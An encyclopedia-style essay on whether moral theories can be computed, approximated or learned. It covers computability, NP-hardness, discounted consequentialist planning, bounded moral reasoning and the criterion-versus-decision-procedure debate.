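# Whether Moral Theories Can Be Computed, Approximated or Learned

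## What it means to say that a moral theory can be implemented

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right, which are wrong, and why. Under act utilitarianism, for example, an act is right when no alternative would produce more total well-being. Another example is a list of duties ranked by priority. Philosophers mostly compare such theories by asking whether their verdicts are plausible and their reasons sound. A separate question is whether a person or machine could work out the verdicts. Two branches of mathematics make that question exact. Computability theory, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, studies what step-by-step procedures can calculate at all, and complexity theory studies how many steps they need.

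The question matters in practice to machine ethics, which tries to build moral principles into computer systems. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines the main families of moral theory with that aim in mind and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The worry is older than the field. Half a century ago, critics of utilitarianism were already complaining that nobody could apply it to a concrete situation. The standard reply, given at the end of this section, applies to people as much as to machines.

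### A theory as a function

The question becomes precise if we treat a moral theory as a function, which assigns one output to each input. The input is a finite text describing a situation. The output is a verdict, which may be "permissible" or "wrong", the name of the act to perform, or a number for how good an act is. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) treat theories of mental capacities this way in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. They distinguish the function from the procedures that might compute it, since a function may have many such procedures or none.

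No published moral theory comes in this form. Someone has to decide what information the description contains, and a verdict can depend only on that information.

Computability is a property of a whole function. If a single moral question has a yes-or-no answer, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A program can also handle any finite list of situations by storing the right verdicts in a table. A moral theory can therefore be uncomputable only if it covers infinitely many situations.

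### Computable, and the halting problem

A function is **computable** if some program stops with the correct answer for every input. Addition is computable, and so is a moral code of ten prohibitions if a program can check each one against a description of the situation.

The best-known function that is not computable is the halting problem, which means determining, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program ever stops when it runs on that input. Running the program does not solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a million steps may stop at the next step or never stop.

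To prove this, suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given any program p and any input x, H stops and prints "yes" if p stops on x, and "no" if it does not. We could then use H to build a second program, D, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops at once. Now consider what happens when D is run on its own text. If D stops, H must have printed "no", which means that D does not stop. If D runs forever, H must have printed "yes", which means that D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

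We can show that other problems are uncomputable by reducing the halting problem to them. Suppose a moral theory says it is wrong to start any automatic process that would run forever. A program that computed this theory's verdicts could also solve the halting problem. If we gave it a situation in which someone is about to start a program p, we could tell from its verdict whether p stops. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program computes the theory.

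Despite the halting theorem, a designer can use a time limit to ensure that a machine thinking about a moral problem eventually stops. The theorem also concerns only programs with no cap on memory. A closed machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore computable for such machines, although running one for 2^n steps is infeasible when n is large. Uncomputability arises in ethics when a theory refers to something unbounded, such as an endless future or reasoning with no last step.

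### Computable to any precision

Many theories assign numbers to acts or outcomes, and most real numbers have endless decimal expansions that no program can finish printing. A weaker standard is that a value be **computable to any precision**, which means that a single program, given any margin of error above zero, prints a number within that margin of the true value and stops.

For most purposes, being able to compute an act's value to any desired precision is as good as being able to compute it exactly. But it may not be enough when the theory requires comparing acts. Suppose act a has value 0, and act b has value 2^−t if a program p stops at step t and 0 if p never stops. To find b's value within an error ε, we can run p for k steps, where 2^−k is less than ε. If p has stopped by then, we output the exact value. If not, we output 0, which is off by less than ε whatever p does later. So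 both values can be computed to any precision. But b is better than a exactly when p stops, so no program can determine for every p whether b is better.

An agent can avoid this problem simply by computing both values to within ε/2 and choosing the act with the higher estimate, which is then at most ε worse than the other. This changes the theory slightly. The rule "choose the best act" becomes "choose an act that is at most ε worse than the best", and an agent who follows the new rule will sometimes do what the old rule counts as wrong.

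### Computable in the limit

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a still weaker notion of computability, Putnam in terms of trial-and-error predicates and Gold in terms of limiting recursion. A function is **computable in the limit** if some program makes successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. The program may change its guess any finite number of times, and it gives no signal when it has settled.

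The halting problem is computable in the limit. A procedure can print "no", start running program p, and change its guess to "yes" if p stops. The guess changes at most once and the last guess is always right, but someone looking at a "no" can never tell whether it is the last. The comparison of acts a and b is also computable in the limit, as is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, its Kolmogorov complexity. Some questions are not computable even in the limit, such as whether a program stops on every possible input.

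Computability in the limit is of little use to an agent with a deadline, because whatever the program has printed by then is compatible with any final answer. It is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a process of inquiry will eventually settle on an answer.

### Tractable

A program that is guaranteed to finish may still take too long to be useful. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar of 30 ingredients. Suppose you know how much you like each ingredient alone, but not how much you will like them together. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, for example, each score above 9 on a scale that goes up to 10, but score −10 when combined. Picking every ingredient you like takes only 30 checks but may produce a horrible salad. To be sure of finding the best salad, you would have to consider all 2^30 − 1 combinations (about 1.07 billion), which would take about 34 years at one per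 second.

The arithmetic is the same for a city with 30 possible budget cuts whose harms interact. For example, residents could put up with losing the clinic or the bus to the next clinic, but not both.

Each new item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. At a billion combinations a second, 50 items take 13 days and 60 items take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 items, which is the figure for one combination a second.)

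Complexity theorists look at how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is **tractable** if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. This definition is crude, since n^100 counts as tractable, but it does not depend on the machine. Any ordinary model of a computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

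### NP-hardness, and what rests on P ≠ NP

The figure of 34 years is for exhaustive search. Whether every method must be slow depends on how the values of the combinations are given. If the only way to learn a combination's value is to try it, then in the worst case an exact method has to try them all, because any combination it left out might have been the best. This result doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. Usually, though, the values follow from a compact set of rules, and a clever program might use the rules to skip most of the search.

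The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates NP with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take hours but checking a completed one takes seconds. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem can be harder than every problem in NP. For example, the halting problem is NP-hard, and no program can solve it.

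A moral calculation can be proved NP-hard without assuming that P ≠ NP. Concluding that the calculation is intractable, meaning that no fast program performs it, does require that assumption, which nobody has proved.

As of early December 2026, whether P = NP is still an open question, although AI systems have settled many related questions in the past few months. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to answer it soon. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and a day later Basu and Sabin quoted him as feeling that a proof is not far off. Most computer scientists also believe that P ≠ NP.

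The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. (3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them.) In October 2026 Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis, and OpenAI published its own refutation. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, but those that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, because the new running times are faster than exponential but not polynomial. The refutations have no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could hold.

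NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and real cases are often easier. Fortnow remarked in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from code-breaking, we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP. This matters for Stenseke's verdict on perfect moral machines. If P ≠ NP, no fast program can apply an NP-hard theory correctly in every situation, but the theory may still be easy to apply in the situations that people actually meet.

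Van Rooij and colleagues show that settling for "good enough" instead of the best does not by itself make a problem tractable. Finding the assignment of values to variables that meets the most conditions in a list is NP-hard. Finding one that meets some chosen number of them is still hard, since the chosen number may be all of them. Restricting the kind of situation can make the problem tractable without lowering the standard. If every condition must be met but each involves at most two variables, deciding whether they can all hold together is tractable.

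### Approximable and learnable

When finding the exact answer takes too much computation, a program can approximate it. An **approximation guarantee** is a proved bound on how far a procedure's answer can be from the ideal one. A **heuristic** is a fast procedure that is known to err on some inputs and may have no such guarantee. Assuming again that P ≠ NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard function errs on infinitely many inputs. If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers for those inputs, and the program would then be both fast and exact, which contradicts the assumption.

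A guarantee that an answer is close to the best one must specify whether it is close in value or in content. Closeness in value means that the recommended act achieves, say, at least 90% of the good that the best act would achieve. Many problems with intractable exact solutions have fast procedures with guarantees of this type. Closeness in content means that the recommended act resembles the best one, which is much harder to guarantee. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that for a large group of NP-hard problems, no fast procedure can always stay within a fixed distance of the right answer unless P equals NP. The budget cuts show why. Suppose a fast procedure always recommended a package that differed from the best one in at most three of the 30 cuts. Only 4,526 packages are that close to any given package. If evaluating one package is quick, a program could evaluate them all and quickly find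 the best, which is impossible for an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP. A procedure with an excellent guarantee in value can therefore recommend a package that has little in common with the one that is best according to the theory.

Guarantees in value also have limits. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than one of the main existing methods is NP-hard (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

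Finally, a theory's verdicts are **learnable** if some procedure can, with high probability, find a rule close to the right one from a limited number of labelled examples.

### Uncomputable, infeasible or indeterminate

A definition of the right act can be hard or impossible to implement for three reasons, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish. The definition may determine an answer in every situation although no program can compute it, as with the rule about processes that run forever. A program may be able to compute the answer but never in time, as with the budget cuts if their number grows. Or the definition may leave some situations without an answer. "Keep your promises and prevent harm" does not determine what to do when keeping a promise would cause harm, unless something settles which duty comes first. "Choose the best act" does not determine what to do if for every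 available act there is a better one.

These obstacles differ in whether a better computer would remove them. An infinitely fast computer would solve the budget problem. It would also solve the halting problem, if "infinitely fast" means that it can complete infinitely many steps and then output a result. No computer could find the theory's verdict on the harmful promise, because the theory doesn't give one. A programmer can write code that always puts promises first, but the code then computes the programmer's decision, which adds a new clause to the theory.

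### Truth and use

Whether uncomputable verdicts count against a moral theory, or only against trying to live by it, depends on a distinction drawn by Bales (1971) in *Act-utilitarianism*. A **criterion of rightness** is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can work it out, while a **decision procedure** is the method an agent follows in choosing an act. Critics had rejected act utilitarianism because it is difficult to apply, and Bales replied that such arguments conflate the two. Act utilitarianism could be the correct criterion even if it is a terrible procedure. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, traces the same distinction through the indirect utilitarianism of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton.

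Chess is a fair parallel. The rules determine which moves are best in every position, even though no player or machine can complete the exhaustive calculation from the opening that would find them. The halting problem supports Bales even more strongly, because each program either stops or does not, although no program can determine which is true for every program.

Graham (2019), in a review of Holly Smith's book *Making Morality Work* that shares its title, sets out the opposing view that ethics is practical by nature, so a moral theory that cannot guide people must be false. One might support this view with the principle that "ought" implies "can", but the principle helps Bales's opponents only if "can" includes knowing which act to perform, which is the point in dispute. A person standing in front of a locked safe can, in one sense, dial the right combination, since nothing stops her fingers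 from making those movements, even though she cannot tell which combination is right.

Smith defends the Usability Demand, which requires an acceptable moral theory to be usable by every agent on every occasion for a decision. In *Making Morality Work*, she considers three responses to theories that seem to fail this demand. The first attributes the failure to agents' limits and leaves the theory unchanged. The second changes the theory so that people with those limits can apply it. She rejects both and argues for the third, a theory with two tiers. The top tier states what is objectively right, and the lower tier is a ranked set of decision guides for agents who cannot apply the top tier directly. A theory meets the demand if every agent can use it at least indirectly, through one of these guides.

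*Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) uses a much-discussed medical case. Dr. Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely (value 50) and the other would kill him (−100), but she has no idea which is which. Drug B would cure him partially (40), and doing nothing would leave him incurable (0). The expected value of A and of C is −25 and that of B is 40, so she should prescribe B, even though she knows for certain that it is not the best treatment. A good guide can thus recommend an act that is certain to be wrong according to the top tier.

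Smith's agents lack information, but an agent may also lack computing time. In one of Smith's examples, a mayor, Katya, must cut the city's budget in the least damaging way but does not know which cut that is. Even with complete information about 30 interacting cuts, she would face about a billion possible packages. Her guides must then be tractable as well as suited to her evidence, and "maximize expected value" may be no easier for her to follow than the theory it stands in for. Smith grants that relatively few people can estimate which act maximizes expected value, which is one reason she wants many guides.

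An agent uses a theory indirectly only if she follows a guide because she believes that it stands in the right relation to the theory. Smith compares Liz, an act utilitarian who maximizes expected utility as the best available way of applying act utilitarianism, with Ned, who might hold that maximizing expected utility is what makes acts right. Ned would be applying a different theory, and applying it directly. The two would make the same choices and could run the same program. But if the program selected an act that later proved worse than an alternative, Liz would have to say that she had done something objectively wrong, and Ned would not.

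How much uncomputability proves against a moral theory therefore depends on how usable one thinks a theory must be. If Bales is right to separate the criterion from the procedure, it proves nothing about whether the theory is true. If every agent must be able to apply a theory directly, uncomputability refutes it, but so does ordinary ignorance, and hardly any proposed theory survives. Smith's requirement allows an uncomputable criterion as long as agents have guides they can follow. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues that even this requirement is too strong. In his view, knowing all the normative facts would still not settle an agent's deliberation about what to do, so no moral theory, computable or not, is universally usable in the sense most relevant to action.

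Uncomputability somewhat weakens one reply that Smith discusses, that the defect lies in the agents and not in the theory. This reply is easy to accept when a better-informed or quicker agent would succeed, but harder when every possible agent who reasons by following rules would fail, because then no agent's success could serve as the standard.

Bales's distinction can defend a theory only if the theory determines which acts are right, even if nobody can find out which they are. A theory that leaves this open is incomplete as an account of what makes acts right. This problem is a greater threat to some theories than to utilitarianism, because they define the right act as the outcome of a process, such as what a person would want after learning every relevant fact, or what she would accept once she had finished reflecting. In these theories the procedure is part of the criterion, so if the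 process has no outcome, or several, there is no fact about which act is right and the distinction cannot defend the theory.

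## Choosing the act with the best consequences

Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, and its simplest form tells an agent to choose the act with the best overall consequences. Whether a program can do this depends on what the agent knows and on how the theory treats the future. Under generous assumptions, the best course of action is computable, but finding it can still take far too long.

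### The problem stated exactly

Suppose that time runs in steps, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent takes one of a finite number of actions, and a known rule, the dynamics, determines the next state of the world from the present state and the action. A function U gives the welfare in each state as a number between −1 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The value of a plan that leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

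U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + γ³U(s₃) + …

and the right plan is the one with the highest value. If a step is a year and γ = 0.9, welfare ten years from now counts for about 35% of what it would count for today.

If the world has finitely many possible states, and γ and the welfare values are fractions, a program can find the best plan exactly. The past affects the future only through the present state, so some best plan always takes the same action in the same state. There are finitely many plans of this kind. Each eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats forever, so its value is a finite sum plus a geometric series. The program can calculate the value of every such plan and pick the plan with the largest.

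Choosing the best plan is harder when states involve real numbers, such as temperatures, because two plans may have values so close that no program can determine which is higher. An agent can still compute a plan's value to any precision by ignoring the distant future.

### What the cut-off costs

Suppose the agent ignores everything after step H. Welfare is never above 1 or below −1, so the step numbered t can add or subtract at most γ^t. The ignored steps together therefore change the plan's value by at most

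γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + γ^(H+3) + … = γ^(H+1)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, 0.9^(H+1) must be no more than 0.001. The smallest such H is 65, so the agent has to look at 66 steps, from 0 to 65. Because the error applies to both plans in a comparison, the agent has to look at 73 steps to guarantee that the chosen plan is at most 0.01 worse than the best.

Suppose U is the average welfare of 8 billion people. An error of 0.01 is then equivalent to a full unit of welfare for 80 million people in the first year, although it is only a thousandth of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

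Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bound disappears. Whatever H the agent chooses, the steps after H may outweigh everything before it, and the sum may not have a finite value (a later section deals with such futures). The guarantee therefore rests on the moral assumption that future people's welfare counts for less. At γ = 0.9 a year, one person's welfare today counts as much as the same welfare for about 940 people 65 years from now. Someone who thinks all of them count equally can't treat the cut-off as a harmless approximation, because it approximates a theory she rejects.

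γ can be read as a probability instead of a preference for earlier people. If the world has a 10% chance of ending each year, 0.9^t is the chance that anyone is alive at step t, and the formula gives expected welfare. But 10% is far too pessimistic. At 0.1% a year, the agent has to look 6,905 steps ahead to keep the ignored part below a thousandth of the largest possible total, the same share as before. The bound also holds only if there is a fixed limit on welfare per step. If U adds up everyone's welfare and the population grows by 12% a year, the total at stake grows faster than a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks it.

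### Searching among the plans

An agent that chooses between two actions at each of 66 steps has 2^66 possible plans, or about 7 × 10^19. A computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need more than 2,300 years to get through them all.

Instead of trying every plan, the agent can start from the last step and work backwards, recording which action is best from each state. The number of operations is roughly the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. A village of 20 people who are each either ill or well has about a million states, and the calculation takes about 140 million operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. For 100 people there are about 10^30 states. With this method, the number of operations grows exponentially with the number of people rather than the number of steps.

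The cut-off makes one version of the problem technically tractable. If γ, the margin of error and the number of actions are fixed, the number of plans is 7 × 10^19 however many people there are, and a constant factor does not stop the running time from being polynomial. However, that is too many plans to check in practice. The result also fails when the agent can treat people individually, because the number of actions at each step then grows exponentially with the number of people.

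In that case even a single step can be NP-hard. An official who has to divide refugees between two camps, separating as many hostile pairs as possible, faces a standard NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT. A fast procedure published by Michel Goemans and David Williamson in 1995 is guaranteed to separate, on average over its random choices, at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. The official could accept 87.8% as good enough, but under the simplest form of consequentialism any division short of the best is wrong.

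The difficulty increases when plans are long. Stenseke cites proofs by Tom Bylander that planning in general is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They are at least as hard as every problem in NP, so if P ≠ NP, no fast program solves them.

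### Breadth, depth and regret

*Bounded Morality*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, distinguishes two ways an agent can simplify a calculation it cannot do in full, which are to reduce its breadth or its depth. The paper represents the world as a network whose nodes are the people or other beings that matter morally and whose links show who directly affects whom. Breadth is the number of nodes and links the agent tells apart. An agent can reduce it by grouping people, but must then treat everyone in a group the same. Depth is the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

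Kanwal and colleagues define **regret** as the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the plan that an agent with limited computation chooses. They define moral progress as lowering average regret without using more computation.

Their worked example concerns a social network with five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two sides. The extremists start with a polarization of 1, the connector with 0.6 and the moderates with 0. A moderator can sanction users once, at the start. A sanction cuts a user's polarization to 0.2 and the user's influence on others to a tenth, but it also creates resentment, which fades by 5% a step and meanwhile raises the user's polarization again. Welfare falls with polarization and with disagreement between linked users, and γ is 0.9. Kanwal and colleagues compare three options:

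| Steps counted | No sanction | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well, because this quickly stops polarization from spreading. But the connector is linked to everyone, and the resentment causes damage later. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone, the best of the three options in the long run. The short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. Under the paper's formula, a horizon of 2 should cover three steps (t = 0, 1 and 2), but the figures cover only two. Adding the third does not change the choice. With the published parameters, the ranking flips once the moderator counts seven steps.

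The moderator could not have learned this from the cut-off bound. After ten steps, the bound still allows an error of about 3.5 in each plan's value, more than ten times the regret at stake. The bound covers the worst case, and the later consequences in this example are much milder.

Too little breadth is just as harmful. If the moderator groups the connector with the extremists, the moderator can't sanction only the extremists, and the regret stays at 0.32 however far ahead the moderator looks. Grouping the two extremists together and the two moderates together adds no regret.

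The example isolates these two effects by assuming away most other difficulties. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the welfare function and the dynamics are known and that the agent finds the exact optimum among the options it considers. An agent who lumps people together has fewer options but still predicts correctly what will happen to each person. A moderator who really saw the connector as just another extremist would probably also mispredict the effects of a sanction.

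The assumption of exact optimization matters most for tractability. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that comparing plans can take exponential time in the worst case, although it may take only polynomial time when people affect only a few others. But the formula from which they derive the trade-off between breadth and depth counts the work of simulating a plan, which is small, and leaves out the work of comparing plans. Looking ten steps ahead in the example takes about five times as much work as looking two steps ahead, and any computer could do either instantly. The example therefore shows what an agent loses by looking less far ahead, but not that looking further is hard.

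Regret is also a measure for an outside observer. To calculate its own regret, an agent would have to know the value of the best plan, and if it knew that, it would have little reason to choose a worse one.

Kanwal and colleagues present the main ethical theories as different ways of using a limited budget on the same problem. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, contractualists consider a few people in great depth, and virtue ethicists act on trained dispositions without looking ahead. They call these mappings caricatures, but more detail would not fix the mismatch in their own formulas, where the contractualist maximizes the welfare of whoever does worst while the true value is the sum of everyone's welfare. If one plan gives two people 10 and 1 and another gives them 4 and 4, the sum favours the first plan, but the contractualist chooses the second, however large the budget.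 The contractualist is therefore not approximating the utilitarian answer, and counting the difference as regret assumes that utilitarianism is right.

### Predicting the consequences

So far the agent has known the present state of the world and how it will develop. Real agents have to infer both from evidence, usually with probabilities. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table for each variable showing how its probability depends on its direct causes.

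Suppose a health official observes an outbreak and wants to know which combination of 40 possible causes best explains it, because the right response depends on the answer. There are about a trillion combinations. Computer scientists use the term "most probable explanation" for the combination that is most likely given the observations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij bring together three results about it in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard. So is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for every q between 0 and 1.

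A rough answer is no easier to find than an exact one, because a network can encode a logical puzzle. The possible causes stand for the puzzle's variables, and the observation is that all the puzzle's conditions hold. Every combination that breaks a condition then has a probability of zero. An explanation whose probability is even a millionth of the highest must have a probability above zero, so it must solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding rough explanations would therefore also solve such puzzles quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

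The letter replies to cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and who answer the objection that such reasoning is intractable by saying that the brain approximates. Kwisthout and colleagues grant that brains approximate and that approximate programs often run fast and perform well, but they point out that such programs do so only on some inputs, and that a theorist should say which. They propose restricting the inputs. If the network has bounded treewidth, meaning roughly that its connections are never much more tangled than a tree's, a program can find the most probable explanation exactly and quickly.

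A consequentialist could keep the theory's standard but limit its range to cases where the causes at work form a network simple enough for agents to find the best act. But as Stenseke points out, there is no guarantee that the real causes form such a network. If an official deletes links from the network until the calculation becomes feasible, the answer will be exact for the simplified network but may be a bad one for the real situation.

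Prediction is easier when the agent knows the present state. It can then simulate the future many times, drawing chance events at random each time, and average the results. On a welfare scale from −1 to 1, about 106,000 simulations are enough to estimate an act's expected outcome to within 0.01 with 99% probability, however many variables the network has. Working out the present state from indirect evidence is the hard part. If the official's observations had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, only about one simulation in a billion would match them, and the rest would be useless.

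Hidden information also increases the number of possible plans. An agent who learns something at each step needs a plan that states what to do after every possible series of observations. An agent choosing between two actions at each of five steps has 32 fixed plans, which ignore observations. If one of two observations follows each action, the number of plans rises to 2^31, or about 2 billion.

When there is no last step, partial observation can make the best plan uncomputable, and Stenseke cites a proof of this by Omid Madani and colleagues. With discounting, the agent can still stop at step H, search the finite number of plans up to that point, and find one within any chosen margin of the best. The theory is then computable to any precision, even though its exact verdict may be uncomputable. But this guarantee still depends on discounting, and the search takes far too long.

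### Which principles are cheaper to check

Studies appear to conflict on whether following rules takes less computation than weighing consequences, as many people who build moral machines assume. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) found that hedonism takes less computation than consequentialism or deontology, the view that acts are right or wrong in themselves. He found that the last two are in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that Reynolds found both take exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with the 2020 journal version of a study by Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel, in which checking a plan takes linear time for deontology but is PSPACE-complete for utilitarianism.

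The definitions explain much of the gap. In the conference version, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, assume that a modeller has given every action and every fact a number for how good or bad it is. They then define several tests for a finished plan:

- The deontological test permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative number.
- The utilitarian test permits a plan if no state that the agent could have reached is better than the one in which the plan ends.
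- The do-no-harm test permits a plan if every bad fact at the end would still have been true had the agent skipped any selection of the plan's actions.
- The Asimovian test, which takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, permits a plan if no alternative plan would have prevented any of the bad facts at the end.

They apply these tests to two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The verdicts are:

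| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The deontological test is fast because the program only has to read through the list of actions. It forbids pushing the man because the modeller has assigned pushing a value of −1 and pulling the lever a value of 0. The modeller has therefore decided before the program starts that pushing is wrong in itself and pulling the lever is not, and such decisions are most of what deontologists argue about.

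The do-no-harm test requires more work, because a plan of 66 actions has 2^66 possible sets of actions to skip. Still, anyone can quickly prove that a plan caused a harm by naming one set that, if skipped, would have avoided the harm. Stenseke reports that tests of this kind are co-NP-complete, which makes them intractable if P ≠ NP.

The utilitarian test is even harder, because just proving that a plan is not the best can take too long. A better state may be reachable only through an extremely long series of actions. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs. With 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every extra disc roughly doubles that number.

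These results concern checking a plan that someone has already made. The deontologist loses much of her advantage when she has to find a plan herself. If she has no duty to act, she can always do nothing, which the deontological test permits. But if she has a duty to rescue someone, she has to find a series of permitted actions that ends in a rescue. This is the ordinary planning problem with the forbidden actions removed, and it is still PSPACE-complete.

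Rules can also reduce the computation a consequentialist needs. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated an environment with ten recurring situations, in which the available actions had outcomes worth between −40 and 40. One program tried every action in each situation, then compared all the recorded outcomes whenever it had to decide. Another also tried every action, but stored the best one for each situation as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best actions, and the program with rules used a twentieth of the computation. The saving depends on the same situations recurring. Both programs also had to try even the worst actions to discover that they were bad, which would be unacceptable if one of them were disastrous.

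### Must a moral theory be tractable?

Stenseke generalises from such results to what he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis, the claim that computational tractability limits moral behaviour, problem-solving and thinking. One use of the thesis is as a standard for moral theories. If a theory aims to guide action, the problems it sets should be tractable for the agents who follow it, and philosophers should revise any such theory that fails this standard.

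Stenseke's definition of tractability covers more than problems solvable in polynomial time. It also includes problems whose running time grows exponentially with only one limited part of the input. Suppose a city is considering 1,000 budget cuts, of which only ten interact. A program can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten and decide the other 990 one by one. Stenseke counts this as tractable as long as the number of interacting cuts stays small. By this definition, a consequentialist theory could be tractable for many everyday decisions but not for national policy.

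The obvious reply is that intractability limits decision procedures but doesn't affect the criterion of rightness. Stenseke anticipates this, noting that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all offered the principle of utility as a standard and not as a strict procedure. His thesis applies to theories only insofar as they aim to guide action. A utilitarian can therefore accept the thesis and say that her criterion was never meant to be consulted when choosing an act. She can even accept that utilitarianism is self-effacing, meaning that people who tried to follow it would do less good than people who followed something else. Stenseke wants the thesis to exclude self-effacing theories as guides to action, which she can also accept.

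But the utilitarian still has to say what people should follow instead. The natural answer is whichever feasible procedure has the best consequences, or at least good ones, and finding such a procedure is also a computational problem. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, studied a version of it. The input is a list of situations, the available actions, a score for how good each action is in each situation, and a class of possible designs for a decision-maker. The task is to find a design whose average score reaches a given threshold. They proved that finding even a good enough design is intractable for three kinds of fast design: a toolbox of simple heuristics, a collection of specialized modules, and rules that balance the quality of a decision against the cost of computing it. A decision-maker that searches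 through every option and picks the best is easy to specify but too slow to use.

Some psychologists argue that people can make good decisions quickly because natural selection has equipped them with good shortcuts. Rich and colleagues use their proofs to show that this argument shifts the difficulty to evolution without explaining how evolution could find those shortcuts. The proofs don't depend on who or what does the searching, so a utilitarian who hopes to derive the best rules of thumb from her criterion faces the same kind of search.

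This weakens the claim that the criterion, though useless for direct decisions, can help us choose which procedures to adopt, but it does not refute the criterion itself. The proofs concern the worst case, so how much they weaken the claim depends on what the world is like. Rich and colleagues suggest that the real world may tend to present tasks that agents can solve.

Comparing two procedures is also much easier than finding the best of all. If someone can score the results from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 3,000 cases is enough to estimate the difference between two procedures' average scores to within 0.05, with 95% probability. A hospital could use this method to keep replacing its triage rule with a better one, though it would never learn how far its rule was from the best possible one.

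The same problem affects a more ambitious part of Stenseke's thesis. He suggests that for any agent, some form of guidance achieves the most moral value possible with that agent's resources, and that this resolves the tension between the ideal and the feasible. Such guidance may well exist, since a computer with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, and one of them must do at least as well as any other. But an agent who cannot compute the best act has no obvious way of finding the best program either.

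Revising a theory until it is tractable faces a further objection. Suppose two ambulance services face identical emergencies. One has a computer that finds the best way to deploy its vehicles in time, while the other has to settle for a plan under which two more people die. If a theory's demands must fit each agent's computing power, both services did what was right. It seems more natural to say that the second service did something worse than it could have done, but that nobody there deserves blame for it. Stenseke also proposes using the thesis to help judge whether a wrong act came from bad values or from a lack of time, memory or knowledge. This use does not conflict with the utilitarian's reply, because calling the second service blameless still requires a separate standard by which its plan was worse.

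## Bringing principles and judgements into balance by computer

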